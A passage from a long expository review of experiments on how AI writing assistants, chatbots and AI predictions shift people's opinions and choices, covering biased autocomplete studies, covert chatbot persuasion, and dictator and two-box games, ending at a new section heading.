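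Such a suggestion resembles a prediction of the writer's own view because it is worded as what the writer is about to say. But it isn't labeled as the writer's view, so the writer has no description of themselves to check and can accept the sentence just because it sounds true.

In the main experiments, researchers chose a side in advance, and the assistant suggested text supporting it, whoever was writing. Because the suggestions weren't attempts to predict the writer's views, these experiments are more like the ones with skewed film ratings than like a test of a digital twin.

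### The first experiment, on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, a third got suggestions in favor of social media, and a third got suggestions against it. The suggestions came from a writing assistant running on GPT-3. When a participant paused, it typed out a continuation in grey, which the participant could accept word by word with the tab key.

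The researchers first steered the model with a hidden instruction placed before the participant's text. But when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions began to support the participant's position, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and will probably continue in the direction the writer has already taken. It would therefore predict the writer's view better than the assistants in the experiment did, and would be more likely to reinforce that view than to reverse it.

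Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts for the side its suggestions supported. Their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted toward that side, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant.

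By a rough calculation that scores the answers −1, 0 and 1 and places the assistant's opinion at the end of the scale, participants moved about 15 to 19% of the way toward that opinion. This is close to how far participants in the television experiments moved toward a displayed rating. However, the assistant never displayed a number, and if its arguments implied a more moderate position, participants moved a larger share of the way toward it.

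The researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, because people might have felt committed to their first answer. Because participants were randomly assigned, the researchers could still compare groups, but they couldn't tell which individuals had changed their minds. At the end, participants reported what they had thought before the task. The assistant shifted even these recollections by about 0.14 standard deviations, so some people may have believed they had held their new view all along.

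Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

### Two experiments on policy questions

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* in *Science Advances*. It reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

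In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. A control group wrote unaided, and another group used an assistant whose suggestions, about 24 words long, favoured testing. A third group wrote without the assistant after reading a list of AI-generated arguments for testing. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group, and the list had a weaker effect.

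About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their views shifted too. This comparison isn't fully randomised, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing were more sceptical of testing to begin with, and comparing them with the whole control group would understate how far their views shifted.

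The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four topics, and GPT-4 provided the suggestions. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Participants who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier answers toward the assistant's side, while the control group did not.

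Regression to the mean is less of a problem here than when each person sees a different prediction. Everyone who received suggestions about fracking saw the same slant, so unusually high and unusually low first answers would roughly cancel out. The control group guards against any remaining drift.

Most participants did not recognise that the assistant had influenced them. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most completely rejected the idea that it had affected their thinking or arguments.

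Some participants in the second experiment read a warning about the assistant's bias before writing, and others learned of it right afterwards. Neither message measurably reduced the shift. If the researchers divided people evenly among a control group, an unwarned group and the two warned groups, each had about 275 people. Groups of that size are large enough to detect the effect of a warning that removes most of a half-point shift, but the effect of one that removes a fifth of it could easily go unnoticed.

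The control groups in these experiments had no assistant, so the results don't show how a balanced assistant, or one designed only to predict the writer's next sentence, would affect opinions. The 2023 experiment partly avoids this problem because it had assistants slanted toward each side. The two groups ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, and since both had an assistant, that difference must come from the slant.

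### From accepting a sentence to holding a view

One explanation for the shift is that writing a view leads people to hold it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this could happen in several ways. People may adjust their opinion to fit their essay to relieve the discomfort of a mismatch, which psychologists call *cognitive dissonance*. They may also read their own essay as evidence of what they think, much as people sometimes justify answers they never gave. Or writing about one side may make its arguments easier to recall when they take the survey.

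Earlier research supports the idea that writing an argument can shift the writer's views better than it supports dissonance as the explanation. In a classic experiment, students write an essay against their own interests, such as a case for higher tuition fees, and only some are free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that those who chose to write it will change their minds more. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, a replication across 39 laboratories found that writing such an essay shifted students' views compared with writing a neutral one, but having a choice made no difference. Being free to reject every autocomplete suggestion may therefore do less than expected either to cause a shift in the writer's views or to prevent one.

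This explanation could also cover the people who accepted nothing and still shifted, because they may have taken up the assistant's ideas in their own words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs of this when they analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. If a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times as high. For text the participant had typed without accepting anything, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

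Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continued what people had already written. Someone who mentioned cyberbullying would see more suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Participants with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and participants with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

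Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Many had stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

Marta could easily do the same. Suppose she starts writing about free buses and the assistant suggests that patients need to reach their appointments, that traffic is bad for children's lungs and that fares are hardest on the poor. She agrees with each sentence and accepts it. She never mentions the cost of parking, which would have been her second point, and she ends up writing a much stronger case for free buses than she had in mind.

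Some writers resisted. Two began to argue against suggestions they disagreed with, and a third typed quickly so the assistant had no time to interrupt. The third looks most like a case of reactance, since that writer was trying to regain the freedom to think undisturbed. The two who argued back were still writing about points the assistant had raised.

A second explanation is that the suggestions contained arguments people hadn't considered. One interviewee said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. The group that read a list of arguments shifted less, which suggests that access to the arguments doesn't fully explain the effect. People may still have learned more from the suggestions because they paid more attention to them. Someone can skim a list before starting, whereas a suggestion appears at the cursor just when the writer is looking for something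 to say.

The third possible explanation is that paid participants accept suggestions they don't believe so that they can finish sooner. In the 2023 experiment, the posts of people who wrote quickly leaned further toward the assistant's side. The effect was about half as large among people who took four to six minutes, but it was still clear. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and Bhat and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved them only about 7.5% of their time. Saving effort also can't easily explain the survey results, because ticking "yes" is no more work than ticking "no".

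An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same suggestions at the same moments. One group could accept them, a second could only read them, and a third would have to copy them out. If writing the words changes people's views, the second group's views should change least. All three groups' views should change about equally if the cause is attention to the arguments.

### Why warnings work better in conversations

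Warnings do reduce the influence of chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a model that was trying to change their political views. Their attitudes changed about 48% less when they saw a short notice that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Also telling them which side the model would take made no clear difference.

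DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, used a more partisan message. Their 2,144 participants discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%. People who read it also wrote more and argued back more.

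That may be why a warning helps in a conversation. A chatbot's messages are separate from the user's, so a sceptical user can dispute them. Autocomplete adds to the writer's own unfinished sentence, which the writer is free to change, so there is no other speaker to argue with. The writer may also check each suggestion for falsehoods and find none, because the bias is in which points the assistant suggests.

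However, this comparison is between separate studies that used different warnings. Science News likens the warning in the autocomplete experiment to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Orchinik and Rand's warning described deliberate persuasion. Their wording might have worked better with autocomplete too. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning has to appear next to the biased suggestion, while the writer is considering it.

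Warnings also failed when AI wrote a person's whole opinion. In the main experiment in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote its own paragraph on the person's behalf. Sometimes it had only the rating and had to guess the reasons, so its paragraph was a prediction of the person's own view.

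The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Of those who preferred it, about half said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. But other people who read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved rated the writers' views as more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, when AI had helped.

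Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. But in a follow-up with 669 new writers, telling them that it tends to do this did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. In a further study, the researchers had the model write several paragraphs and automatically selected the one expected to distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph only 49% of the time, down from 59%. People seem to like some of the qualities that make the text inaccurate, such as its confidence, so their approval is weak evidence that it represents them well.

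### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic people wrote or talked about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot, similar to ChatGPT, and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

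Eight weeks of this hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used the unmodified chatbot throughout, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

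Part of the gap arises because 40% of the treated group never encountered the hidden message. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the site to create more openings.

We can correct for this by dividing the average effect by the extra share of people who encountered an argument for the assigned side because of the instruction. That share was 51 percentage points, so the effect was about 0.068 standard deviations among the people the instruction reached. Missed exposure therefore explains a factor of two, and the remaining factor of about five must have other causes.

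Message length is probably one reason the hidden and open persuasion had different effects. A typical hidden attempt contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Another reason is timing, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. The corrected effect of the hidden persuasion was 0.14 among people who had a natural opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, and 0.087 among those who had one within a week. This suggests that the effect fades, but people's own behaviour determined which group they were in, so other differences between the groups could also explain the pattern.

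Repeating the weak message did not make it more persuasive. The weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building over the eight weeks. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasive messages encountered more than twice as many as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views did not change more.

In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which praised social media to some and gave others a balanced view. The experiment was similar to the 2023 autocomplete experiment in topic and effect size, and it added a measurement three weeks later.

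| Attempt at persuasion | Shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete favouring social media, compared with no assistant | 0.22 |
| Autocomplete criticising social media, compared with no assistant | 0.19 |
| Assigned chat praising social media, compared with a balanced chat | 0.17 |
| The same chat, three weeks later | 0.10 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
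| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion, people it reached | 0.068 |

Participants were slightly more likely to notice the hidden persuasion than the autocomplete experiments might suggest. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations), but a company that tried this would risk losing users.

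### Reading laboratory shifts as real-world ones

Laboratory experiments measure how much a message shifts the views of people who see it under conditions that make them pay attention. To estimate the average effect on everyone who uses a product, we have to multiply that shift by the share of users who would see the message in ordinary use. Suppose a biased email assistant shifts people's views by half a point when they write about the death penalty, but only 2% of its users ever do. The average shift across all users is then 0.01 points, far less than in the laboratory. Even a shift that small could matter in a close vote if millions of people use the same assistant.

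The size of this discount for missed messages depends on the product. The hidden chatbot could act only when someone mentioned money or jobs, whereas a site that displays predicted views on free buses shows them to everyone who opens the page. Exposure among those users is nearly complete, as in the laboratory, so the discount mostly disappears. It still applies to estimates for the whole city, since most residents will never visit the site.

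The other reasons for a smaller effect could still apply. A single number is a much briefer message than a conversation, and Marta may vote weeks after seeing it. The chatbot and the autocomplete assistants also argued for a fixed side, often against the user's own view. An honest prediction is usually closer to what the person already thinks, so they have less distance to move.

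## AI predictions of people's own choices in two money games

In two recent sets of experiments, researchers told people that an AI had predicted their next decision, and most of the decisions involved real money. In a game about generosity, people saw the prediction before choosing how much to give away. In a game with two boxes, the prediction stayed hidden until after they had chosen, but it determined what one of the boxes contained. People seemed to resist the prediction in the generosity game and defer to it in the box game.

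### Reactance as a response to being predicted

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. Reactance is the urge to restore a threatened freedom. According to the summary in *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004), the threatened option often becomes more attractive, and people think less of whoever made the threat. The urge is stronger when the threat seems personal, so an order from a boss provokes more reactance than a shop running out of an ice cream flavour.

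People can feel reactance even when someone tells them to do what they already wanted to do. Brehm's example is a Mr Smith, who usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons but sometimes potters in his workshop instead. One Sunday his wife tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house. He now wants to play golf much less than he otherwise would, and the workshop becomes his favourite option.

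An AI prediction could provoke reactance if it makes a choice feel settled, even though it is not an order and removes no options. Marta, for example, might vote against free buses just to prove the AI wrong.

### A forecast of how much people will give

In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) looked for this effect in the dictator game, a standard economics experiment. One player receives 200 points, worth £2, and decides how many to send to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. All 754 participants, recruited online in the US and the UK, made this decision. The computer then paired them and randomly picked one decision from each pair to count.

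Before the game, participants answered questions about themselves, including their age, gender, education, income and number of siblings. A classification model trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games used these answers to predict whether a person would send 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200. The prediction expressed no uncertainty: "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points."

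The classifier picked the correct one of three ranges for 61.7% of earlier decisions not used to train it. Participants read that it was about 85% more accurate than a random guess, which is true because a random guess would be right a third of the time. But by the researchers' rough count, about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been more accurate than the classifier.

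In practice, the classifier predicted the middle range for 710 of the 754 participants, or 94%. Marta and Tomas would very probably have read the same "personalized" prediction, despite their different answers. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a prediction they believe is about them, whether or not it reflects much about them.

Gorny and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. A control group read about the AI tool and its three possible predictions, then learned that they would not receive one, although the tool still made predictions for them. A second group saw their predictions before deciding.

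In the third group, a "human expert" had decided whether participants would see their predictions. The researchers included this group to test whether human oversight, which laws on AI often require, softens people's reactions. The experts were three people from an earlier survey who used AI tools at least weekly. Two had approved the tool and one had refused it, and the computer matched each participant with one of the three at random. Participants matched with the refuser read that the expert "did not find the tool helpful" and that they would see no prediction.

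### A model in which people value feeling free

Gorny and colleagues explain why someone might depart from a correct forecast with a short model. Let x be the amount a person gives and f the forecast of that amount. The person's satisfaction is:

U = u(x) − αx + v(p)

Here u(x) is the satisfaction from giving x, and αx is the cost of giving it. The last term, v(p), is the pleasure of believing in one's own free will, where p is the probability the person assigns to being free rather than predictable. In the model, free people's choices often land far from the forecast f, while predictable people's choices land close to it, so a large gap between x and f raises p.

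Without a forecast, the person gives whatever amount makes the first two terms largest. If they are then shown a forecast of exactly that amount, giving it would count as evidence that they are predictable. They therefore give a slightly different amount, because a small change from their best choice makes them feel freer and hardly reduces their satisfaction.

Suppose Marta would give 80 points and the forecast is exactly 80. Moving d points away lowers her satisfaction by 0.01d² units, but feeling free adds 0.2 units per point. Her net gain, 0.2d − 0.01d², is largest when d is 10, so giving 70 and giving 90 are equally good for her. The model therefore predicts that people who like feeling free will depart from the forecast, but not that they will become less generous.

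The experiment displayed ranges, which changes the calculation. If the forecast is 51 to 100, giving either 70 or 90 would match it. To give an amount outside the range, Marta would have to give at least 101 points or at most 50. By giving 101, she would lose 4.41 units and gain only 0.2 for being one point outside the range, so she would stay at 80.

Someone who planned to split the money equally, however, could prove the forecast wrong by being slightly more generous. Sending 101 points instead of 100 would cost them one penny. Many people seem to have had this option, since control participants whose hidden prediction came true gave 46.8% of their points on average, close to an equal split.

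### What people gave

The researchers measured how far each gift fell outside the predicted range. The distance is zero for gifts inside the range, negative for gifts below it and positive for gifts above it. The table also includes an estimate, based on the published averages, of how often the predictions came true.

| Group | Average share given | Average distance from predicted range (percentage points) | Predictions that came true |
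|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 35.8% | −2.9 | about 59% |
| Prediction shown by the AI | 31.5% | −4.3 | about 63% |
| Prediction shown after an expert approved it | 31.7% | −4.2 | about 64% |
| Prediction refused by an expert | 29.1% | −6.9 | about 54% |

Seeing the AI's prediction reduced giving from 35.8% to 31.5% of the endowment (p = 0.019), or by about 9 pence. It did not significantly change how far people's choices were from the predicted range (p = 0.196). An expert's approval made no clear difference to either result.

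Gorny and colleagues conclude that knowing a prediction "may steer individuals away" from it, and they consider reactance a key mechanism. But people can give less without defying a prediction. For example, someone who planned to send 100 points but sends 60 after reading "between 51 and 100" has become less generous while still acting as predicted.

### Whether the lower giving was defiance

People do not appear to have defied the AI's predictions after seeing them, since that would have made fewer predictions come true. The published averages imply that about 59% of the control group gave an amount inside their predicted range, compared with 63% of people who saw the AI's prediction. In the control group, people inside the range gave 46.8% on average and people outside it gave 20.2%, so about 59% must have been inside to produce the group's overall average of 35.8%. The 63% comes from the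 same calculation.

The predictions therefore came true slightly more often when people saw them. With about 250 people per group, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support widespread defiance. This check also catches departures above and below the range that cancel out in the average distance. Some people may still have defied their predictions while about as many others moved into the predicted range.

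A different explanation is that the range changed which amounts seemed acceptable. A person who feels they ought to send 100 points may read "between 51 and 100" as a sign that 60 is normal. That would be a kind of assimilation, in which people feel free to keep more because the range includes lower amounts.

Gorny and colleagues consider this possibility. After the game, they asked participants what they thought others would give and which amounts were socially appropriate, and found no significant differences between the groups. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because participants answered after making their own decision and may have used the range as an excuse without changing their beliefs about anyone else.

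The people whose expert refused the tool gave the least, although they saw no prediction they could defy. Their behavior is therefore the hardest to explain as reactance to predictions. The researchers suggest that these people were repaying unkindness with unkindness, though the stranger who received the money had nothing to do with the refusal.

The estimate for this group is also imprecise. Judging by the averages, it included only about a quarter of the people assigned to an expert, or roughly 65 participants. Their giving was 6.7 points below the control group's, with a standard error of 3.0.

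Still, the result suggests that the displayed range may not be what lowered giving. The three less generous groups read that the tool could use their answers to make a prediction for them, while the control group read a more general description. Perhaps people became less generous because they felt analysed. Participants' general concern about data privacy did not explain the results, but a general attitude is a poor measure of how someone felt during the game.

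### Two ways of splitting the sample

Gorny and colleagues also looked separately at people whose choices fell inside the AI's predicted range and people whose choices fell outside it. Among people inside the range, average giving was 46.8% in the control group and 41.4% in the group that saw the prediction. Among people outside it, the averages were 20.2% and 14.7%. Giving was about five points lower in both cases among those who saw the prediction, but this doesn't necessarily mean that seeing it lowered their giving.

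The problem is that people's gifts determine which subgroup they belong to, and seeing the prediction may have changed their gifts. Suppose three people would give 100, 60 and 0 points without seeing a prediction, and the tool predicts 51 to 100 for all of them. The two who fulfil the prediction average 80, and the other gives 0. If seeing the prediction makes the second person give 40 instead of 60, the average gift rises to 100 among those who fulfil the prediction and to 20 among those who don't.

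Both subgroup averages have risen by 20 points, although one person gave less and nobody gave more. In a real sample, people crossing the boundary can distort the averages in either direction. Statisticians call this conditioning on an outcome. It doesn't affect the figures for how often predictions came true, because they only describe each group, but it means the split can't show how an accurate prediction affects people.

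Splitting participants by what the tool predicted would avoid the problem, since the predictions depended only on answers given beforehand. But only 44 participants had a prediction outside the middle range, too few for a useful comparison.

Participants were also split by their scores on a personality questionnaire completed after the game. They rated statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me", which measure how easily someone feels reactance in general. Among people who scored above the median, those who saw the AI's prediction gave amounts averaging 3.6 points further below the predicted range than those in the control group. Among everyone else, seeing the prediction made almost no difference.

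This is the experiment's best evidence for reactance, but it has two weaknesses. The gap between the two effects is 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.3, so it could be due to chance. Also, among the highly reactant people, those whose expert refused the tool fell even further below the range, by 6.5 points. They may have been annoyed that a stranger had made a decision for them, which would be reactance to the decision rather than to a prediction.

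### Older experiments with clearer defiance

A 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, described by Gorny and colleagues, comes closer to showing people defying a prediction. Participants took a personality test and then repeatedly chose between two card designs. Partway through, they learned that the test had predicted their upcoming choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People in the medium and high groups went against the predictions more often than people in the low group.

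Participants had only two designs to choose from, so picking the other one clearly went against the prediction. It also cost them no money, because their payment was flat. The researchers invented the predictions and their claimed accuracy. The result suggests that a claim of high accuracy can make people resist a prediction. In the television experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, a prediction that sounded more reliable seemed to pull ratings toward it more strongly. Both could be true, because people may welcome accurate information about a show they haven't seen and resent an accurate forecast of what they will do.

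Fitzsimons and Lehmann found that students strongly defied advice about granola bars. The students read descriptions of four possible bars, two of them clearly better than the others. They then read a recommendation about one of the bars and chose which they would like. 93% chose one of the good bars when a health magazine advised against it, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. Similar advice from a shopper at a taste test had no significant effect.

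The defiance depended on having a real choice. In another experiment, some students expected that they might receive the bar they chose, while others expected a bar picked at random. After an expert advised against the good bar, 95% of the students with a real choice picked it, compared with 44% of the others. In a third experiment, 79% of highly reactant students chose the bar after being advised against it, compared with 36% of less reactant students.

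However, these students already liked the better bar, so they could defy the expert who advised against it by taking the bar they wanted. A person can defy an accurate prediction only by giving up their preferred option. If Marta wants free buses and reads that she will vote for them, she can only prove the prediction wrong by voting against them. Defiance should therefore be rarer with accurate predictions than with unwelcome advice. An inaccurate prediction is more like the magazine's advice, because Marta can reject it and keep her own view.

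Evidence that reactance changes opinions is more mixed. In 1968, Sensenig and Brehm argued that people shift their attitudes away from a message that threatens their freedom to decide what to think. *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, used their method in two experiments, but its principal analysis did not find this shift.

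### Two boxes and a hidden prediction

In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied people who knew that an AI had predicted their choice but not what it had predicted. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants, were based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

Participants see two boxes, A and B. They can take both, which philosophers call two-boxing, or only Box B, which is called one-boxing. An AI has supposedly predicted their choice beforehand. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Participants know these rules and know that nothing they do now can change what is in Box B.

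| Participant's choice | AI predicted only Box B | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

One argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays exactly $1 more whatever the AI predicted, and the choice can't change a prediction already made.

The opposing argument treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Suppose Marta thinks the AI has probability p of being right about her, whichever option she takes. If she takes only Box B, she can expect 3p dollars. If she takes both, she gets the certain dollar, plus $3 if the AI was wrong, so she can expect 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars. Taking only Box B has the higher expected payoff when p is greater than two-thirds. At 80%, for example, she can expect $2.40 from Box B alone and $1.60 from both.

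Philosophers have disagreed about these arguments for decades, so taking one box isn't plainly irrational. But no AI predicted anything in these experiments. In Study 1, Box B always contained $3, so people who took only that box earned $3 when they could have earned $4 by taking both.

### How often people gave up the certain dollar

In Study 1, 41 of 100 people who believed an AI had predicted their choice took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 who believed a random wheel had determined the contents (p = 0.025). The AI appeared as a picture of a robot whose eyes followed the participant's cursor.

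Study 2, with 601 participants, tested whether a more convincing predictor would have a larger effect. Some people first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, which asked about a recent expensive purchase and their attitude to risk. Its instructions were to make them feel understood, then say that it knew what they would do next. The conversation made no difference to one-boxing, which 42% of people chose after the chat and 45% chose after only reading that an AI had predicted their choice. When a random generator filled the box, 15.3% one-boxed.

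In the two studies together, about 43% of people facing an AI took only Box B, compared with about 18% of people facing a random device. Naito and Shirado estimate a pooled odds ratio of 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of people who took one box divided by the number who didn't, so this doesn't mean 3.39 times as many people took one box. The odds ratio was about 2 in Study 1 and above 4 in Study 2, mostly because fewer people facing the random device took one box in Study 2.

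Study 3 used stories instead of money. In one, a company makes offers only to job applicants it predicts will not interview elsewhere. Its decision is already final when another firm invites the applicant to an interview. Across three such stories, people gave up the extra option in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when human experts had, and 10.6% when the story mentioned no prediction.

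Human experts had a stronger effect than AI (p = 0.032), which suggests that people defer to predictors in general. But some participants may not have accepted that the decision was final. One declined the interview so as not to "jeopardize getting an offer", which is a sensible worry in real life because companies can withdraw offers. Participants may also have thought a hiring manager was more likely than software to hear about the interview and take offence, which could explain part of the difference.

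### Whether one-boxing is deference

Naito and Shirado call their explanation *predictive binding*. It requires a person to believe that the AI can predict what they intend to do, and to expect to act as they intend. Taking only Box B then seems linked to finding $3 in it. This is deference only in the sense that people accept the AI's authority as a predictor. They don't follow its prediction, because they don't know what it is.

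Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy only partly support this account. In Study 2, they expected the AI to match their choice about 62% of the time and the random generator to match it close to 50% of the time. But taking only Box B earns more on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62%, the expected payoff is $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both boxes. People who took one box also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both.

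The researchers infer that one-boxers reason differently, treating their own choice as evidence of what is in the box. In a statistical model of the choices, this reasoning had a weight of 0.68 when an AI made the prediction and 0.44 when the device was random. The probability that the weight was higher for AI was only 82.6%, so the data don't establish that AI changes how people reason.

Some participants took one box for nearly the opposite reason. One wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." Others expected the AI to see them as cautious and predict that they would take both boxes, so they took only Box B to outwit it. That is the worst possible response to such a prediction, because under the rules Box B would be empty and they would get nothing.

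These people were resisting a prediction they imagined, but Naito and Shirado count them together with people who deferred to the AI. The paper quotes such answers but doesn't report how common they were. Naito and Shirado point out that people who knew more about AI were more likely to take one box, which makes ignorance of AI an unlikely explanation. Participants also had to pass a comprehension check on the rules. But someone who knows a lot about AI and passes the check can still lose track of the rules while trying to outguess an opponent.

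Asking people what they thought the AI had predicted would help separate the two motives. Among those who took one box, people who thought the AI had predicted that choice were deferring to it, while people who thought it had predicted both boxes were trying to defy it.

### Five rounds with the same prediction

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others, that they would take both boxes.

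When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% in the first round to 69.3% in the last, because more people took both. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling dynamic, in which people's belief in the AI leads them to act as it predicts, much as a published poll might help produce the result it shows.

Ordinary learning could produce the same pattern. An AI that always predicts both boxes leaves Box B empty, so taking only Box B wins nothing and taking both wins $1. After a round or two with no winnings, Marta would start taking both boxes even if she thought the AI was useless.

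The other half of the participants, for whom the AI always predicted one-boxing, provide a partial test. If predictions make people more likely to choose what was predicted, one-boxing should have become more common in this group, but it stayed about level. The test isn't conclusive, because Box B was full in every round and taking both boxes would have paid $4 instead of $3. The predictions' influence could have offset the incentive to take the extra dollar. But people who took only Box B won $3 each time and saw the AI apparently predict their choice correctly, so they also had little reason to switch.

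Naito and Shirado also emphasize that 30.6% of the people in the two-box group still took only Box B in the last round, twice the 15.3% who did so with a random generator in Study 2. They treat this as evidence that people keep believing in the AI after it fails repeatedly. Participants had seen four results, not five, when they made their last choice. The people in Study 2 played only once, so we don't know how many would still take one box after four rounds with a random generator.

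The researchers left out a random group because a random generator that always left the box empty would require deceiving participants. They could avoid the deception by spinning a wheel once at the start and using the result to decide whether Box B is filled in all five rounds. Comparing people whose box was left empty by the wheel with people whose box was left empty by an AI would show how much of the change came from learning which choice earns more.

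### Why the same person could do both

Participants in Gorny's study seemed to resist a prediction, while those in Naito and Shirado's seemed to defer to one, but the two games rewarded people for different things.

| | Dictator game | Box game |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prediction | A trained classifier | No real prediction |
| What people knew before choosing | The predicted range | Only that a prediction existed |
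| Effect of the prediction on payment | None | It filled or emptied Box B |
| Main result | Giving fell by about 4 points | One-boxing rose from about 18% to 43% |

Suppose Tomas believes that AI can predict him very well and dislikes the idea. In the dictator game, he can act on that dislike without penalty by giving an unexpected amount. In the box game, he has a reason to take only Box B, because his belief leads him to expect $3 in it. He would seem to resist AI in the first game and defer to it in the second, although his opinion of it is the same in both.

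It also matters whether people know what the prediction is, because Tomas can only defy it deliberately if he does. When it is hidden, he has to guess, and some of the people who tried to outwit the AI in the box game probably made the choice they believed it would reward. An experiment could separate these influences by showing the prediction to a random half of participants and letting it affect the payment of a separately chosen random half, so that all four combinations occur.

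The games measured how much money participants shared with a stranger and which boxes they opened, not their policy views. The results also can't give a value for the pull w, because the box game showed no prediction before the choice and the dictator game showed nearly everyone the same range. People can usually change a stated policy view without losing anything, so defiance could be more common than in a game played for money, except among people with a long-held position to defend.

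A situation like the box game could arise in politics. Suppose a city offers places on a transport panel to residents who its model predicts will be willing to compromise. Marta hears about this after the city has chosen the residents but before it announces their names. If she reasons like the one-boxers, she might give moderate answers in the city's next survey, as though that made it more likely that she had already been chosen. Her stated views would then have changed even though she never saw a prediction.

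If an experiment hides the predictions from a control group but the group knows that a model has predicted their views, that knowledge alone could change their answers. Comparing them with people who saw the predictions would miss that part of the effect. A third group that is told nothing about predictions would reveal it. Gorny and colleagues had no such group, since even their control participants read about the AI tool before deciding how much to give.

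## False reports of people's own political answers

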